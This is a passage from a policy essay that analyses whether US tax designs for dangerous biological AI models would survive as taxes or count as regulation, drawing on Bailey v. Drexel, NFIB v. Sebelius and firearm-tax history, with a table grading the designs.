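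If Congress exempted small AI developers from a tax but still made them register, the register would be in much the same legal position as the silencer register in 2026. Congress could probably justify it under the commerce power, since developers sell and share models across state lines, but would be wise to cite that power in the law.

The Byrd rule would be a bigger obstacle. The simple-majority route that Faivre and Cen favor might work for a tax rate, but a register of untaxed models or a requirement to test them for dangerous capabilities could fail for the same reason as the gun deregulation. A design that relies more on such requirements therefore benefits less from being a tax.

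### Child labour and health insurance

The Supreme Court has sometimes refused to treat a charge as a tax. In 1919 Congress put a 10% tax on the annual profits of companies that knowingly employed children below certain ages or for excessive hours. The government billed the Drexel Furniture Company in North Carolina about $6,300 because a boy under 14 had worked in its factory. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court struck down the tax as a penalty.

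The Court objected that a company owed the full 10% whether it had employed one child for a day or hundreds for a year. An employer who honestly didn't know a child's age owed nothing, and knowledge normally matters for punishment, not taxation. The law also let workplaces be inspected by Labor Department officials, who usually enforced labour standards rather than collected revenue.

The Court used the same factors in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) and reached the opposite result. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment, which it called a penalty. The Court upheld the payment as a tax. A person who paid instead of buying insurance had complied with the law. The payment was usually far less than the price of insurance. Someone earning $35,000 a year was expected to owe about $60 a month, when a policy would cost around $400. The government didn't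 have to prove that anyone knowingly did wrong, and the tax authority collected the money without threatening prosecution.

Congress later cut that payment to zero as well. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the taxing power could no longer support the insurance requirement. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided that question.

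If a multiplier covers a whole training run once the model is "primarily" biological, a slight change in the mix of data can alter the tax bill nearly tenfold. This is the defect that troubled the Court in *Bailey*, and apportionment removes it.

The comparison of prices in *NFIB* suits corrective taxes less well, because a corrective charge is supposed to cost more than a cheap precaution that would prevent the harm. If a developer can avoid a $6 million hazard charge by installing a $50,000 safeguard, the comparison makes the charge look like a penalty because it is 120 times the cost of the precaution. A better sign is whether a developer who pays has broken any rule. The charge is a fine if the law requires the safeguard and charges developers who refuse it.

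Congress could still regulate most dangerous models openly under the commerce power. The cases are useful here mainly because judges have had to decide when a government is using a tax to do something else.

### Grading the designs

The table applies the tests to the differentiated charges and includes two versions of the release charge. The flat charge here applies to every new biological model, because limiting it to dangerous models would require hazard bands.

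| Design | Is paying a realistic choice? | How can the developer cut the bill? | What must officials decide? | What remains at a zero rate? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain multiplier | Often at 10, rarely at 600 | Use less compute or change field | The model's field | A short return | Tax, if the multiplier is moderate |
| Apportioned data rate | Usually, unless the multiplier is extreme | Use less compute or less hazardous data | How much compute went on listed data | Data records and audits | Tax with intrusive audits |
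| Hazard band | Mainly for rich developers | Remove dangerous abilities | How dangerous the model is | A full assessment | Regulation with a price |
| Flat charge on every biological model | Not for most universities at $6 million | Make fewer models | What counts as a new model | A list of models | Tax if low, ban if high |
| Fixed release charge | Yes, if the developer can afford it | Keep the weights private | Whether the weights are public | Notice of release | Tax on publishing |
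| Release charge with a safeguard discount | Yes, if the developer can afford it | Add safeguards or keep the weights private | How much danger remains | Safety tests | Regulation with a price |

The domain multiplier's grade depends on how large the multiplier is. For a model trained with 10²² FLOP, a multiplier of 10 roughly doubles the cost of compute, but few academic groups could pay the tax at a multiplier of 600.

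A differentiated tax also depends on keeping the category simple, which is difficult even for physical objects. The National Firearms Act covers rifles with barrels shorter than 16 inches, and anyone can measure a barrel. But some pistols have stabilizing braces, attachments that can make them resemble short rifles. In January 2023 the Justice Department issued a rule with a list of "factoring criteria" that classed most pistols with attached braces as short-barreled rifles. The rule was later vacated, so owners who had followed it could withdraw their registration applications, according to ATF's *Information Regarding Pending NFA Forbearance Applicants*. A category for "virus design" would probably produce more such disputes, because officials can't measure a model's purpose the way they can measure a barrel.

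The apportioned rate comes closest to an ordinary tax while still treating dangerous data differently. Scientists would have to decide which data to list, but they could do this once for all developers, and auditors would then only have to measure how much listed data each developer used. But if Congress wanted the tax to catch tiny amounts of viral data in huge models, the multiplier would have to be high enough to ruin a university group that trained only on viral proteins.

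A fixed release charge is the easiest to administer, because officials can see whether a developer has published its weights. A developer that doesn't want to pay can still build the model and keep it on a server. But harmless and dangerous models would face the same charge unless officials sorted them first.

The tax designs that most closely match the charge to the harm also look the most like regulation. This is hard to avoid without a measurable quantity that tracks the danger. If officials tax compute, they will charge many models the wrong amount, and to correct this they would have to judge each model, which is much of a regulator's job.

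### A licence that anyone can buy

A tax that has turned into regulation is worrying because it leaves tax officials to make decisions better suited to a licensing agency. A competent licensing agency employs specialists, publishes its criteria, explains its decisions and lets applicants respond before it refuses them. It can also attach conditions to a licence or revoke it. Tax officials are trained to check returns and collect money, so they would have to place protein models in hazard bands without the agency's expertise or procedures.

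Faivre and Cen say that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI specialists. They see an advantage in taxes because a government can put a price on a measurable activity without prescribing technical requirements or settling disputed definitions of AI. A tax on compute has this advantage, but a hazard band requires the government to hire biologists and argue about definitions.

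A hazard charge also gives a strange result when officials judge the hazard correctly. They might conclude that a model could help someone start an epidemic, yet have no power to stop its release once the developer had paid the charge. A licensing agency that reached the same conclusion could refuse permission.

Defenders of differentiated taxes can reply that a price is better than a ban for most models because it lets developers who pay go ahead. Suppose ten groups each want to build a model with an expected cost to others of $6 million. Eight of the models are worth $2 million each, and the other two, which would help design vaccines, are worth $15 million each. A ban on all ten gives up $18 million of net benefit from the vaccine models. A $6 million charge on each model stops the eight and lets the two go ahead, and officials don't have to know which groups have the valuable projects.

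American gun law has used both taxes and bans. Until 1986, a civilian could pay $200 and register a newly made machine gun where state law allowed it. Congress then froze the civilian supply, so an ordinary buyer can't legally get a new one at any price. The millions of registered silencers show that people can keep using a taxed category if the tax is low enough.

A tax allows projects that someone can pay for, which aren't always the most beneficial ones. If a university's vaccine model is worth $15 million to patients but only $1 million to the university, a $6 million tax will stop it. To keep it going, a government would have to subsidize the project or waive the tax, and officials would then be choosing projects much as a licensing agency does.

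Separating risk classification from tax collection would answer part of the criticism. A safety agency could assign models to risk bands, publish its reasons where that was safe, and hear appeals, while the tax authority collected the tax for each band. This would be regulation with a tax attached, and Congress would need to give the agency its own legal authority and budget. It could work for moderately risky models, where a mistake would be harmful but bearable. If releasing a model could plausibly lead to an epidemic, the agency should be able to refuse the release, however much the developer offers to pay.
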